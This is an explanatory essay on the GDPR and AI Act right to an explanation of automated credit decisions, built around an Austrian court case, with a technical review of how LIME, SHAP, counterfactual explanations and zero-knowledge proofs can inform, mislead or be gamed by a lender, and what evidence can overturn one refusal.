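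Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if access would endanger a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that a country can't decide this in advance for every case. A company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. So an Austrian court could test the agency's formula on the 100 other scores without showing CK any of them, although the CJEU did not say that the court must run this test.

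### Did the right exist at all?

Lawyers had been arguing about this since before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. In a 2017 paper, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision. For CK, the general explanation would be that the agency scores people by age, sex and address, while the specific one might be that she was refused the contract because of her address. Wachter and her colleagues thought the GDPR did not entitle people to the specific kind.

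Wachter and colleagues based their argument on the wording. A right to "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. Article 15's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which cover what companies must tell people about the use of their data. Companies usually have to provide this information before they have decided anything, so it can only be general. Wachter and colleagues saw no reason to read the same words differently in Article 15.

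Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if people can do something with it, such as contest a decision, which requires knowing about their own case. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation are as separate as they look. If a system always gives the same answer to the same inputs, a full enough account of how it works can be applied to one person's data to explain the decision about her. The Vienna professor's formula would have worked this way.

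Margot Kaminski, in *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019), thought people on both sides of the argument had paid too little attention to how European law works in practice. Courts and regulators read a text like the GDPR together with its preamble and official guidelines, and she thought these supported a right to more than a general description. She also saw explanations to individuals as one part of a larger system of oversight that includes audits of the companies.

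The CJEU largely agreed with Selbst and Powles. It held that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result, mainly because, much as Selbst and Powles had argued, people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. It accepted that Articles 13, 14 and 15 belong together, but did not conclude that a general description was enough. It also relied on recital 71 and the guidelines, much as Kaminski would have expected. The ruling largely went against Wachter and Mittelstadt, but the judges suggested using counterfactual explanations for CK, a method Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with Chris Russell in 2018.

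The ruling would have been much less useful without *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a December 2023 ruling by the same court. That case involved SCHUFA, the main German credit agency, and a woman who had failed to get a loan. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it when deciding about the contract. Otherwise, a credit agency could say that its customer makes the decision, and the customer could say that it doesn't know how the score works. Because of the earlier ruling, CK could demand an explanation from the agency that had calculated the score and knew how it worked.

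The right still applies only to decisions that a computer makes alone, a limit Wachter and colleagues had pointed out. If an employee of the phone operator had seriously considered the application and treated the score as one factor among several, CK might have had no such right against either company.

### Austria after the ruling

The Vienna court, rather than the CJEU, decides the dispute, according to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). No final decision on CK's claim seems to be public. However, the Austrian authorities have applied the ruling to other people. Less than two weeks after the judgment, the data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body that represents credit agencies.

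In May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court decided a complaint that someone else had made in December 2018. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the agency had denied making automated decisions and claimed to have no specific score for the complainant. The court case revealed that it had sent companies scores for this person in 2016 and 2018, again indicating very good creditworthiness. The agency claimed trade secrecy but, despite repeated requests, never gave the judges the material it wanted to protect. They ordered it to provide a proper explanation within four weeks. It is probably the agency from CK's case, since the agency in each case merged with another company on 29 September 2021.

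Other people have found it harder to show that they have the right at all. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, heard the case of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. Such companies check customers' credit before letting them pay by invoice or in instalments, and their software may reject customers automatically. The data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain the score, and a lower court upheld the order because the agency's customers generally rely on such scores. The agency objected that having "somehow, somewhere, sometime perhaps" contributed to an automated decision could hardly be enough.

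On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed. Nobody had established what the mail-order company decided about this man or how much his score influenced the decision, and the possibility that it had played a part was not enough. To have a right to an explanation, a person therefore needs evidence of a decision in his own case, not just of an industry's general practice. CK had that evidence because the operator gave her its reason. A customer who notices only that a shop no longer offers him payment by invoice may not know that anybody looked up his score. Before he can demand an explanation, he has to use the ordinary right of access to ask the agency who received his data and the shop what it recorded about him.

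Some phone operators now publish general accounts of their credit checks. Magenta's *Erklärung über die involvierte Logik in der Bonitätsprüfung bei T-Mobile Austria GmbH* (2026) is one example, though there is no sign that Magenta was the operator that refused CK. Magenta sends applicants' details to the credit agency CRIF and gets several scores back. One uses only records of payment problems, such as unpaid debts and insolvencies. Another also uses the applicant's age, sex, name and address. It includes the address because defaults are more common in some areas than others. Neither score uses income or wealth. A machine-learning model then estimates the probability of default on the contract. The threshold depends on whether the contract includes a phone that the customer pays off over time.

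A customer can learn a lot about the system from this information, but not why it turned her down. The information is roughly what Wachter and colleagues thought the GDPR required, but she can ask for more under the 2025 ruling. Magenta also warns that a score may change even if the customer's own data have not, because it depends partly on statistics from CRIF's whole database. An auditor who wants to reproduce last year's refusal therefore needs last year's statistics as well as the customer's file.

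### The AI Act and American refusal letters

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act created another right to an explanation. It covers seriously adverse decisions that a company or public body bases on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

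Unlike the GDPR right, this right also covers decisions in which a human makes the final decision. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, which in CK's case would be the phone operator. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so CK would have little use for it. It might not cover her case anyway, because if the agency really gave each item equal weight, its formula may be too simple to count as AI under the Act. CDBF thinks the CJEU's ruling could help courts decide how much Article 86 requires.

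Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, and the effect on Article 86 is unclear. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the delay covered the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so that wording would not change its date. However, the sections the Commission proposed to postpone include the rules on which systems count as high-risk. A company could argue that, until those rules apply, there are no high-risk systems whose decisions it has to explain.

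In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long required a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B sets out the details. The lender usually has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify her of its decision. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. The reasons must be the ones it actually used, but according to the official commentary, it doesn't have to explain how or why they counted against her. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason, even if she can't tell from this whether she has moved too often or too recently.

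This duty is in the Act itself, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's April 2026 policy change on disparate impact did not abolish it. American applicants get less detail than the CJEU said CK was entitled to, but they get it sooner, whether a person or a program made the decision. An accurate one-line letter naming the main reason would have told CK more than the agency did in years of litigation.

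### What CK could learn from a proper explanation

Suppose the agency finally complies and writes to CK that it used her age, sex and address, that the address lowered her score the most, and that she would have reached the operator's threshold with an address in the next district. She now knows roughly what rule the agency applied and can check the data it used. If the address belongs to someone else with the same name, she can demand a correction. The CJEU noted that the right to check the data comes from the opening words of Article 15(1) rather than from the right to an explanation.

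CK can also learn from the letter which input made the difference, provided that the agency is honest and its method of working out the reasons is reliable. She has reason to be cautious about its honesty, given what it told her before. The agency can explain her score, but the operator chose the threshold and may have had other grounds for refusing her, so she may need an answer from both companies.

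CK can't tell from the letter whether the refusal was right about her. The LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Germany, explained that a credit score places a person in a group whose members, taken together, meet their payment obligations at a certain rate. CK may belong to a group with a poor rate and still have paid her €10 every month. Her bank statements would be better evidence of that, but she would have to show them to a human reviewer, and their effect would depend on what the reviewer is willing to reconsider.

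The letter confirms that the agency used her sex, but not whether this counted against her. The judges suggested describing how different data would have changed the result, which suits this question very well because the agency only has to change the entry for her sex and recalculate the score. This helps less with ethnic origin, which is not in the data, although her address may be a proxy for it.

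CK would also learn nothing about how often the agency misjudges people. Even the 100 other scores the professor wanted would not show this, because they come without any record of who later paid their bills.

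## How far to trust LIME and SHAP on one loan refusal

CK can learn from the agency's letter only if the agency worked out its reasons properly and reported them honestly. Working them out is easy if the formula adds up points for age, sex and address. But a common type of credit model adds up the outputs of hundreds of *decision trees*, each a chain of yes-or-no tests such as "is her income below $30,000?" Nobody can tell why one applicant scored badly by looking at hundreds of trees, so a lender with such a model needs a separate method of finding reasons.

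The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and the search for a counterfactual explanation. LIME and SHAP both divide the output among the input features. To compare the methods, suppose a bank's model uses only income and debt. It estimates that an applicant has a 0.20 chance of repaying, and the bank refuses her because it lends only above 0.80.

### How LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches work

LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The idea is that even a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one person. For our applicant, LIME works like this:

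1. Make up several thousand applicants by randomly changing her income and debt.
2. Run the bank's model on each of them and record the scores.
3. Give each made-up applicant a weight, which is smaller the more they differ from her.
4. Find the simple formula that best matches the recorded scores, counting the applicants with the largest weights most.

The usual weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real applicant and σ is a number that sets the size of the neighbourhood. Someone at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and someone twice as far away gets only 0.02. Suppose the best formula is

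score ≈ 0.20 + 0.01 × (extra income) − 0.02 × (extra debt),

with both amounts in thousands of dollars. The two slopes are the explanation. For someone like her, a thousand dollars of debt matters twice as much as a thousand dollars of income. The formula also implies that she would reach 0.80 by paying off $30,000, but LIME fitted it to people near her, and it may be badly wrong that far away.

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the formula can be wrong even for applicants close to this one if the model's scores are highly nonlinear there. Whoever runs LIME also has to choose a distance measure, a way to generate made-up applicants, and the value of σ. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys the many variants that now exist.

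LIME has been useful to developers. In one of the original tests, a program sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and got 94% right. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer who sees this can check the data and fix the problem, so the explanation only has to raise a suspicion. A refused loan applicant usually can't check the explanation she is given, so she needs it to be right.

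SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, compares the applicant's score with the average score of a comparison group. It divides the difference among her features, using a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose the group is everyone who applied to the bank, and their average score is 0.70. To see what her income does, the bank keeps her income, fills in other applicants' debts one after another, and averages the scores, which gives 0.50. Doing the same with her debt and other applicants' incomes gives 0.60. Her actual score, with both her income and her debt, is 0.20.

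If we add her income first, the score falls from 0.70 to 0.50, so income contributes −0.20. Adding debt then lowers it to 0.20, so debt contributes −0.30. If we add debt first, it contributes −0.10 and income contributes −0.40. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two orders, which gives −0.30 for income and −0.20 for debt. These add up to the full change in the score, −0.50.

For any number of features M, the SHAP value of feature i is

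φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from the comparison group. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this share is always one half. Twenty features can form more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts that suit the type of model.

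Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of assigning contributions to features has three desirable properties. The contributions add up to the model's actual output, a missing feature contributes nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it at least as much as before. But the proof takes the figures v(S) as given. These depend on whom the bank compares her with and how it fills in the unknown features, so SHAP can give different answers for the same refusal. The usual shortcut fills in unknown features as if income and debt were unrelated, so some of the combinations may not resemble any real applicant.

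To produce a counterfactual explanation, the bank searches for the smallest change to her file that would get her the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed the method, describes this as finding the "closest possible world". *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple search of this kind. Its program picks some random directions, such as "less debt" or "a bit less debt and a bit more income", and takes small steps in each until the decision changes. It then keeps the approved file closest to the original.

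Which change counts as nearest is partly arbitrary. Suppose she would get the loan with $24,000 less debt, or with $38,000 more income. The first change is smaller in dollars, but it may be much harder for her to make. Comparing features in different units is harder still, since nobody knows how many dollars of debt equal a year of credit history. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that features are rarely directly comparable. The 2017 paper suggests giving people several different counterfactuals, which seems sensible and also makes it harder for a lender to mention only the least embarrassing one.

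A counterfactual is the easiest of these explanations to verify, because an auditor only has to rerun the model with $24,000 less debt. An attribution such as "income contributed −0.30" has no equally simple test.

### The comparison group can change the main reason

When the bank compares the refused applicant with all applicants, her income is the main reason for the refusal. Suppose it instead compares her only with the applicants it approved, whose average score is 0.90. Replacing only their incomes with hers lowers the average to 0.65. Replacing only their debts with hers lowers it to 0.55, so debt has the larger effect in this comparison.

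| | All applicants | Approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature known | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Her income alone | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Her debt alone | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| SHAP value of income | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| SHAP value of debt | −0.20 | −0.40 |

The main reason is now debt, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Both calculations are correct. The first compares her with everyone who applied, and the second with the people who succeeded. The second seems closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, but I doubt many people would guess from a letter which comparison the bank had used.

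This also lets the bank play down a feature it would rather not discuss. It can try several groups and report the one that makes that feature look least important, without giving any false numbers. An auditor should ask which group the bank used and whether it chose that group before seeing the results.

### Whether a SHAP value shows what would help

A SHAP value of −0.30 for income doesn't mean that our applicant would score higher if she earned more. Suppose an even simpler model uses only income, and scores her at 0.20 and the comparison group at 0.50 on average. SHAP must attribute the whole gap of −0.30 to income, whether an extra $1,000 a year would raise her score, lower it or leave it unchanged, because the calculation doesn't use the scores of people who earn slightly more than she does unless they are in the group.

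*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods with two properties. First, the values must add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output over the comparison group. Second, if the model just adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's value must depend only on that feature's own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method often used on neural networks, have both properties, but LIME does not.

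The theorem is about using SHAP values to tell how a model responds to small changes in one feature, such as whether the score rises or falls with income. If the model could be any member of a rich enough family, such as neural networks of reasonable size, the family always contains one model whose score rises with the feature and one whose score falls, and both give the feature exactly the same SHAP value. So no rule for reading the values can be guaranteed to do better than a coin flip. If a rule is guaranteed to identify models whose score rises at least 70% of the time, there is some model whose score falls that it also labels as rising at least 70% of the time.

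This result covers the worst case, and the methods might work better on a real bank's model. To test them in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and took 20 cases from each dataset. For each feature they tested, they checked whether the methods could tell if raising or lowering it would increase the output more, and if the output responded much to it. They found the true answers by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range and rerunning the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the case sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

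One part of the test seems a little unfair to SHAP. The researchers took a positive SHAP value to mean that raising the feature would increase the output. But an applicant with a low income will often get a negative value for income because a higher income would help her. Other researchers have read SHAP values this way, so that reading was worth testing. The theorem also covers every other way of reading them.

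A feature that matters a lot can have a SHAP value near zero if its effects in different parts of the comparison group cancel out. Yet Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that concluded that entry requirements with SHAP values near zero had no effect on the results.

The exception is a model that is a weighted sum of its features. If the features are treated as independent, each SHAP value is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's figure and the group's average. Anyone who knows both figures can recover the weight by dividing the SHAP value by that difference, unless the applicant is exactly average on that feature.

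For other models, the remedy is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. It takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90% reliability, whether changing ten features by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. By the same formula, five runs are enough for a single feature. A bank can easily do either (LIME often uses 5,000 runs), but it's hard for a customer who has to submit a new application for each run.

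### Features that overlap

Even a correct account of what the model did may depend on chance in its training. Suppose salary and bonus rise and fall together, so either predicts repayment about equally well. Training may build the model's trees mostly on salary, but with different random numbers it might have built them mostly on bonus and produced an equally accurate model.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) turn this into a short proof in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They want a ranking of features to be *faithful* (it matches the model), *stable* (it stays the same when the model is retrained) and *complete* (it puts every pair of features in order). If two models are equally good but one relies more on salary and the other more on bonus, a faithful ranking has to differ between them, so it can't be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to call the two features tied, which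 means giving up completeness.

To see how common this is, they took 77 public datasets and trained 20 models on each with XGBoost, a popular program for building models out of decision trees, changing only the random numbers between models. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed places in more than 10% of the models. By that measure, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with 20 or more features.

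The survey established only that some pair of features swaps ranks in 68% of datasets, and that pair could be the ninth and tenth. Caraker and colleagues go further in their introduction, where they write that the most important feature changes. The rankings are also mainly *global*, meaning they average the size of each feature's SHAP values over many people, whereas a refusal letter needs a ranking for one person.

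Caraker and colleagues argue that rankings for individuals are, on average, at least as unstable as the overall ranking, because averaging over people smooths out some of the variation. This is plausible for the size of the values, but I don't think it has to hold for their order. Suppose income is clearly the main reason for half of the applicants and debt for the other half. The two are nearly tied overall, so a tiny change in the model can reverse their overall order without changing any applicant's main reason.

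For more direct evidence about individuals, they simulated 10,000 loan applications with five overlapping kinds of income (salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity) and three unrelated features, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2% got a different top reason depending on which model the lender used. The most common swap was between salary and bonus. A lender could avoid that swap by giving "income" as the reason, which is probably what it should do anyway.

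The simulation was close to the worst case, because the five kinds of income were so alike. Features swap often only if they overlap and matter about equally. In breast cancer data from biopsy images, two measures of the size of cell nuclei with a correlation of 0.98 swapped in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2% because one clearly mattered more. On 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable. Caraker and colleagues suggest that income and the ratio of debt to income can swap about half the time in a credit model, but in their own test on invented credit data, the two features swapped 8% of the time.

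One proposed solution is to train many models, usually at least 25, and average their SHAP values. Features that overlap completely then get roughly equal averages. This worked well in some tests, but the order of the two measures of nucleus size still differed between averages of 25 models roughly 30% of the time.

Averaging is a good way to find out which features matter in the bank's data, but it is less suitable for explaining one refusal. The applicant's refusal came from only one of the 25 models. If that model relied on her salary and ignored her bonus, an average that attributes the refusal to both is wrong about her case. An auditor who wants to know which input made the difference has to examine the model that made the decision. The auditor can still use the other 24 to check whether they would have refused her too.

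### How the bank records age

The result can also depend on how the bank prepares its data. A bank may pass a customer's age to its model as 37, or as "30 to 39". Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested whether this choice changes LIME and SHAP explanations, using a model that predicts from American census data whether someone earns over $50,000. Patel trained the model once, then grouped ages in six different ways before passing them to it. In the crudest version, everyone under about 41 counted as 29. Each time, Patel used LIME and SHAP to explain the predictions for the same 120 people.

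LIME and SHAP both use random numbers, so their values change a little between identical runs. Patel first measured this run-to-run variation by rerunning each method on the original data. In all six versions, the SHAP value for age typically changed by more than the run-to-run variation, by factors of 2.4 to 59. The LIME value for age did so in only two versions, partly because LIME's results vary much more from run to run. Depending on the version, 45% to 94% of people had a "large" change in their SHAP value for age even though their predicted class stayed the same.

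"Large" here means larger than 95% of SHAP's random variation, which was tiny. Even in the crudest version, the contribution of age typically moved by only about two percentage points of predicted probability. We should also want some movement, because the model was receiving a different age. The three most important features typically stayed the same in every version. So this study gives little reason to worry about a letter that lists the main reasons, but more reason to worry about one that gives precise percentages.

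Patel's figures also show a more serious problem with LIME. In a typical case, its simple formula accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the model's outputs for inputs close to the applicant's, and in one case in five it accounted for less than half. A bank that uses LIME can calculate this percentage for every refusal, and an auditor should ask to see it.

LIME and SHAP also often give different reasons for the same decision. Krishna and colleagues documented this in 2022, and found that people who use the methods tend to choose between them by improvised rules of thumb. Some disagreement is to be expected. In our invented case, LIME puts debt first because a dollar of debt changes the score more than a dollar of income. SHAP, which here compares her with all applicants, puts income first because her income sets her apart from them the most.

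### A bank that wants to hide its reasons

So far we have assumed that the bank wants to find the real reasons, but a bank that discriminates would rather have an explanation that nobody can contest.

In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed how to build a biased model that looks unbiased when checked with LIME and SHAP. LIME and SHAP both run the model on made-up people, many of whom look unlike anyone real. The attacker trains a second program to tell made-up people from real ones, then uses a biased model for the real people and a harmless one for the rest. Slack and colleagues tested this on data about reoffending (from COMPAS), violent crime and credit. LIME and SHAP correctly ranked race or sex as most important in the openly biased models, but pointed to irrelevant features in the disguised ones. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack and repeats part of the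 experiment.

Chauhan and colleagues got nearly identical results on the COMPAS data. They also tried multiplying each feature's LIME and SHAP values together, which made the disguise less effective. But they tested this only against programs built to fool one of the two methods, and an attacker who knew about the combination could build a program to fool both.

A dishonest bank doesn't even need such a clever model if the customer sees only the explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare it to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and blames their shoes. Suppose a bank refuses a woman of 62 because of her age, which we'll assume is illegal. It can hide this in three steps:

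1. Apply the real rule, which uses age, and refuse her.
2. Invent a second rule that ignores age and also refuses her, such as "refuse anyone with debts above $15,000".
3. Send her a truthful explanation of the second rule.

She can check that her debts are above $15,000 and that the bank refused her, and both facts fit the letter. But an honest bank that really used the second rule would have sent her the same letter, so she can't tell the two banks apart.

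The bank can always find a second rule that ignores age and still refuses her, because that rule only has to give the right answer for one person. Half of all possible rules that ignore age would refuse her, since each rule that accepts her has an opposite that refuses her. Improving LIME or SHAP would not help, because the bank could apply the improved method correctly to the wrong rule.

She might discover that the reason in her letter was false by learning about other people, for example that the bank lent to someone with debts of $20,000. Le Merrer and Trédan look for an *incoherent pair*, two people who match on every permitted feature but get different decisions. Such a pair exists if and only if a forbidden feature changes some decision. Finding one proves that the bank is hiding something, but failing to find one proves nothing until somebody has tried every combination.

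Finding a decision that changes with a forbidden feature can take many tries. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on German credit data and treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status (one feature in the data), age, and being a foreigner. They then swapped the values of these features between real customers' files. Changing sex and marital status altered only 0.27% of decisions, and changing all four features at once altered 4.25%.

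At those rates, having a 99% chance of finding such a pair would take about 1,700 tested pairs for sex and marital status, or about 110 if all four features change together. (The paper gives 2,555 and 160, which are the numbers for 99.9%.) A regulator with access to the model could run those tests in seconds, but a customer would need hundreds of fake applications, and the bank would probably block her long before she finished.

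The Vienna professor's plan to test CK's formula on 100 other people's scores would avoid this problem, since the customer would not have to submit any applications.

### Simpler models and cryptographic proofs

One way to avoid these problems is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. Lundberg and Lee themselves write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. If the bank used a short table of points for income, debt and payment history, it could send the applicant the table and her figures. She could then add up the points and see what would have got her the loan.

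For a decision as consequential as a loan, a simple model seems the best place to start. It may predict less accurately than a complex one, but the bank can measure the difference on its own data before choosing. The model also has to be simple enough for people to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that seeing the weights isn't enough to understand a weighted sum with hundreds of features.

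Some of the earlier problems remain even with a simple model. To name a "main reason", the bank has to decide whether to compare her points with those of all applicants or only the successful ones. Overlapping features can still swap importance when the bank retrains the model. And the bank can send her a false table unless she can verify that it is the one the bank used. Le Merrer and Trédan show how to do this with a single decision tree. The bank removes every test that involves age and keeps the branches she followed. The resulting tree is easy to read, still leads to a refusal, and contains no test of age.

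Cryptography can help with that last problem. *ExpProof* lets a bank prove that it calculated a LIME explanation correctly from a particular model, while keeping the model secret. The bank first publishes a *commitment*, a string of characters that it calculates from the model. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and the bank can't later pretend that the string came from a different model.

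When a customer applies, the bank sends her the decision, the explanation and a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a calculation on secret data is correct without revealing the data. Her computer checks the proof against the commitment. She and the bank both contribute to the random numbers that determine LIME's made-up applicants, so the bank can't keep drawing samples until it gets a convenient one. In tests with standard LIME on neural networks, Yadav and colleagues needed at most a minute and a half to produce a proof and 0.12 seconds to check it.

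This would stop the bank from inventing a second rule after it has refused someone, because the new rule would not match the commitment. It would not stop the trick Slack and colleagues found, because their disguised model can be a single program that treats real and made-up people differently. The bank could commit to that program and give a valid proof that LIME detects nothing wrong. The proof also wouldn't make LIME's formula any more accurate.

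Researchers have also worked on proofs of other steps. A bank could use the method in *ZKBoost* (2026) to prove that it trained an XGBoost model on a dataset it had committed to, without revealing the model or the dataset. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes ways to prove which model produced an output with less computation.

I think a proof of the model's output could help a refused applicant more than a proof of the explanation. She could ask the bank to run her file again with $24,000 less debt, and to prove that the new score came from the model that refused her. That would settle whether the $24,000 led to the refusal, without LIME, SHAP or a comparison group. If the debt belongs to someone else, she would still need other evidence to show that.

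## What evidence can overturn one refusal

To get a bank's refusal reversed, an applicant has to show that it was wrong. Proof that the bank would have lent to her if she had owed $24,000 less is not enough, because the refusal could still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues have tried to work out which evidence is enough. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants who score above 0.80, and it refuses Nora because she scores 0.70.

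Freiesleben and colleagues judge the refusal by the bank's own standards. They don't question its aim of lending to people who will repay, or its choice of 0.80. By their two tests of correctness, the refusal is wrong about Nora if she would have repaid, and wrong given her features if

p(x) > τ but p̂(x̃) ≤ τ.

Here p(x) is the share of people with her true features who repay, and τ is the threshold. The bank has only a model, p̂, and a file about her, x̃, and either can be wrong.

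Nora could also accept the refusal, pay off some debt and apply again, which researchers call *recourse*. To do that, she needs to know which of her features she can change. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) points out that contesting a decision requires different information. Nora would need to know what the bank got wrong or should not have used, which the bank may not want her to find out.

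### Why a strange explanation is not enough

An explanation that conflicts with common sense can make a decision look wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit data. It refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Common sense suggests that such a small difference shouldn't matter and that asking for more money shouldn't help.

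At least one of those two decisions looks wrong, but the only error may be the approval of 1,382. Freiesleben and colleagues show this with a model that has one feature, x, and an approval threshold of 0.5. The true chance of repayment is x. The model's score is 2x up to x = 0.5, then falls back towards zero. An applicant at 0.20 scores 0.40, so the model correctly refuses her. A similar applicant at 0.26 scores 0.52 and gets a loan he shouldn't have. If she complains that someone almost identical was approved, she exposes the error in his approval but doesn't show that her refusal was wrong.

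LIME has a similar weakness. Near x = 0.60, this model's score falls as x rises, although the true chance of repayment rises. LIME would reveal that the slope has the wrong sign, but approving the applicant at 0.60 is still correct because her score of 0.80 and her true chance of 0.60 are both above 0.5. Approval is also correct for everyone close to her.

The third method they examine is Anchors, which comes from the inventors of LIME. It looks for a few conditions that almost guarantee the decision, such as "any loan of more than 31 months to someone with this kind of current account is refused". Nora might reply that anyone with large savings should get the loan. If that is true without exception and she has large savings, her own rule already proves the refusal wrong, and Anchors adds nothing. If she doesn't have large savings, the mistake she has found is about other people, not her.

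The intuition that nearly identical applicants deserve the same decision can't hold in every case. Any threshold can separate two such applicants, as a cutoff of 0.8 separates scores of 0.799 and 0.801. A chain of nearly identical applicants connects the best to the worst, so if each neighboring pair got the same decision, everyone would.

The German model judged 68% of the test applicants correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70%. That population-level result is a better reason to stop using the model than any odd explanation of a single refusal.

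Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision. A strange explanation can still easily be enough for a review. They also make an exception for traits the bank is forbidden to use. If changing only Nora's race would have got her the loan, she has a strong complaint of discrimination, whether or not she would have repaid.

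### Wrong data in the file

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal, and the simplest is evidence that the data were wrong. Nora asks for her file and finds that it still lists a car loan she paid off in the spring. She has a letter from the lender to prove it. The bank removes the loan and reruns the model, and her score rises from 0.70 to 0.78.

If the score had risen to 0.82, the bank would have had to reverse the refusal or stop trusting its own model. It could not dismiss the model's result for the corrected file and still have reason to rely on the same model for the original one. At 0.78, she has proved that the file contained an error, but the refusal may still have been correct.

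A counterfactual explanation is a poor way to find such errors. "You would have been approved with $5,000 more income" may be true, but Nora would learn nothing from it about the car loan. Huang and Grote recommend asking applicants to check their whole file, which is cheaper and catches every error the applicant can recognise.

### When equally good models disagree

Next, Nora asks whether another, equally accurate model might have approved her. Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to train a random sample of such models and show each applicant the models' decisions on their application. The bank has to choose the sample without looking at Nora's file, because otherwise it could search for models that give the answer it wants.

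The bank should correct the file before it counts how many models approve it. Suppose 38 of 100 models approve Nora's corrected file and 62 refuse it. If her features warrant a loan, 62 of the models are wrong about her, and if they don't, 38 are. So a model drawn at random from the 100 has at least a 38% chance of being wrong about her. In general, that chance is at least the smaller of the shares that approve and refuse.

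The 38% is weaker evidence about Nora's refusal than it seems, because it describes how the bank picks a model, and she already knows what the chosen model decided. The figure is also the same whichever side is in the minority. If 95 models approved her and the bank happened to use one of the other five, she would have an excellent case, but the formula would give only 5%, the same as if 95 had refused her. She should ask for each model's decision and its score. Models that score her 0.79 and 0.81 hardly disagree, while scores of 0.50 and 0.95 would mean that the bank knows very little about people like her.

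The most generous rule sides with the person whenever even one model does. Under that rule, the bank would have to lend to her, since 38 models would. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) tested the rule using data from prisons in Catalonia, which have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Singh and Castillo built 78 models of similar accuracy to predict who would commit another crime within five years of release and go back to prison for it. Two models picked at random agreed on about 91% of people, but for about 30% of people at least one model disagreed with the rest.

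Siding with the person cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as reoffenders from 43% with a single model to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Among the 1,881 people in the test, that means roughly 200 fewer false alarms and 75 more missed reoffenders.

Singh and Castillo call this rule a "built-in appeal", and the rule makes sense where a false alarm can keep someone in prison. But some of the improvement may have little to do with disagreement. The training data left out recently released people who had not reoffended, so the models probably predicted reoffending too often, and any rule that lowered the scores would have helped.

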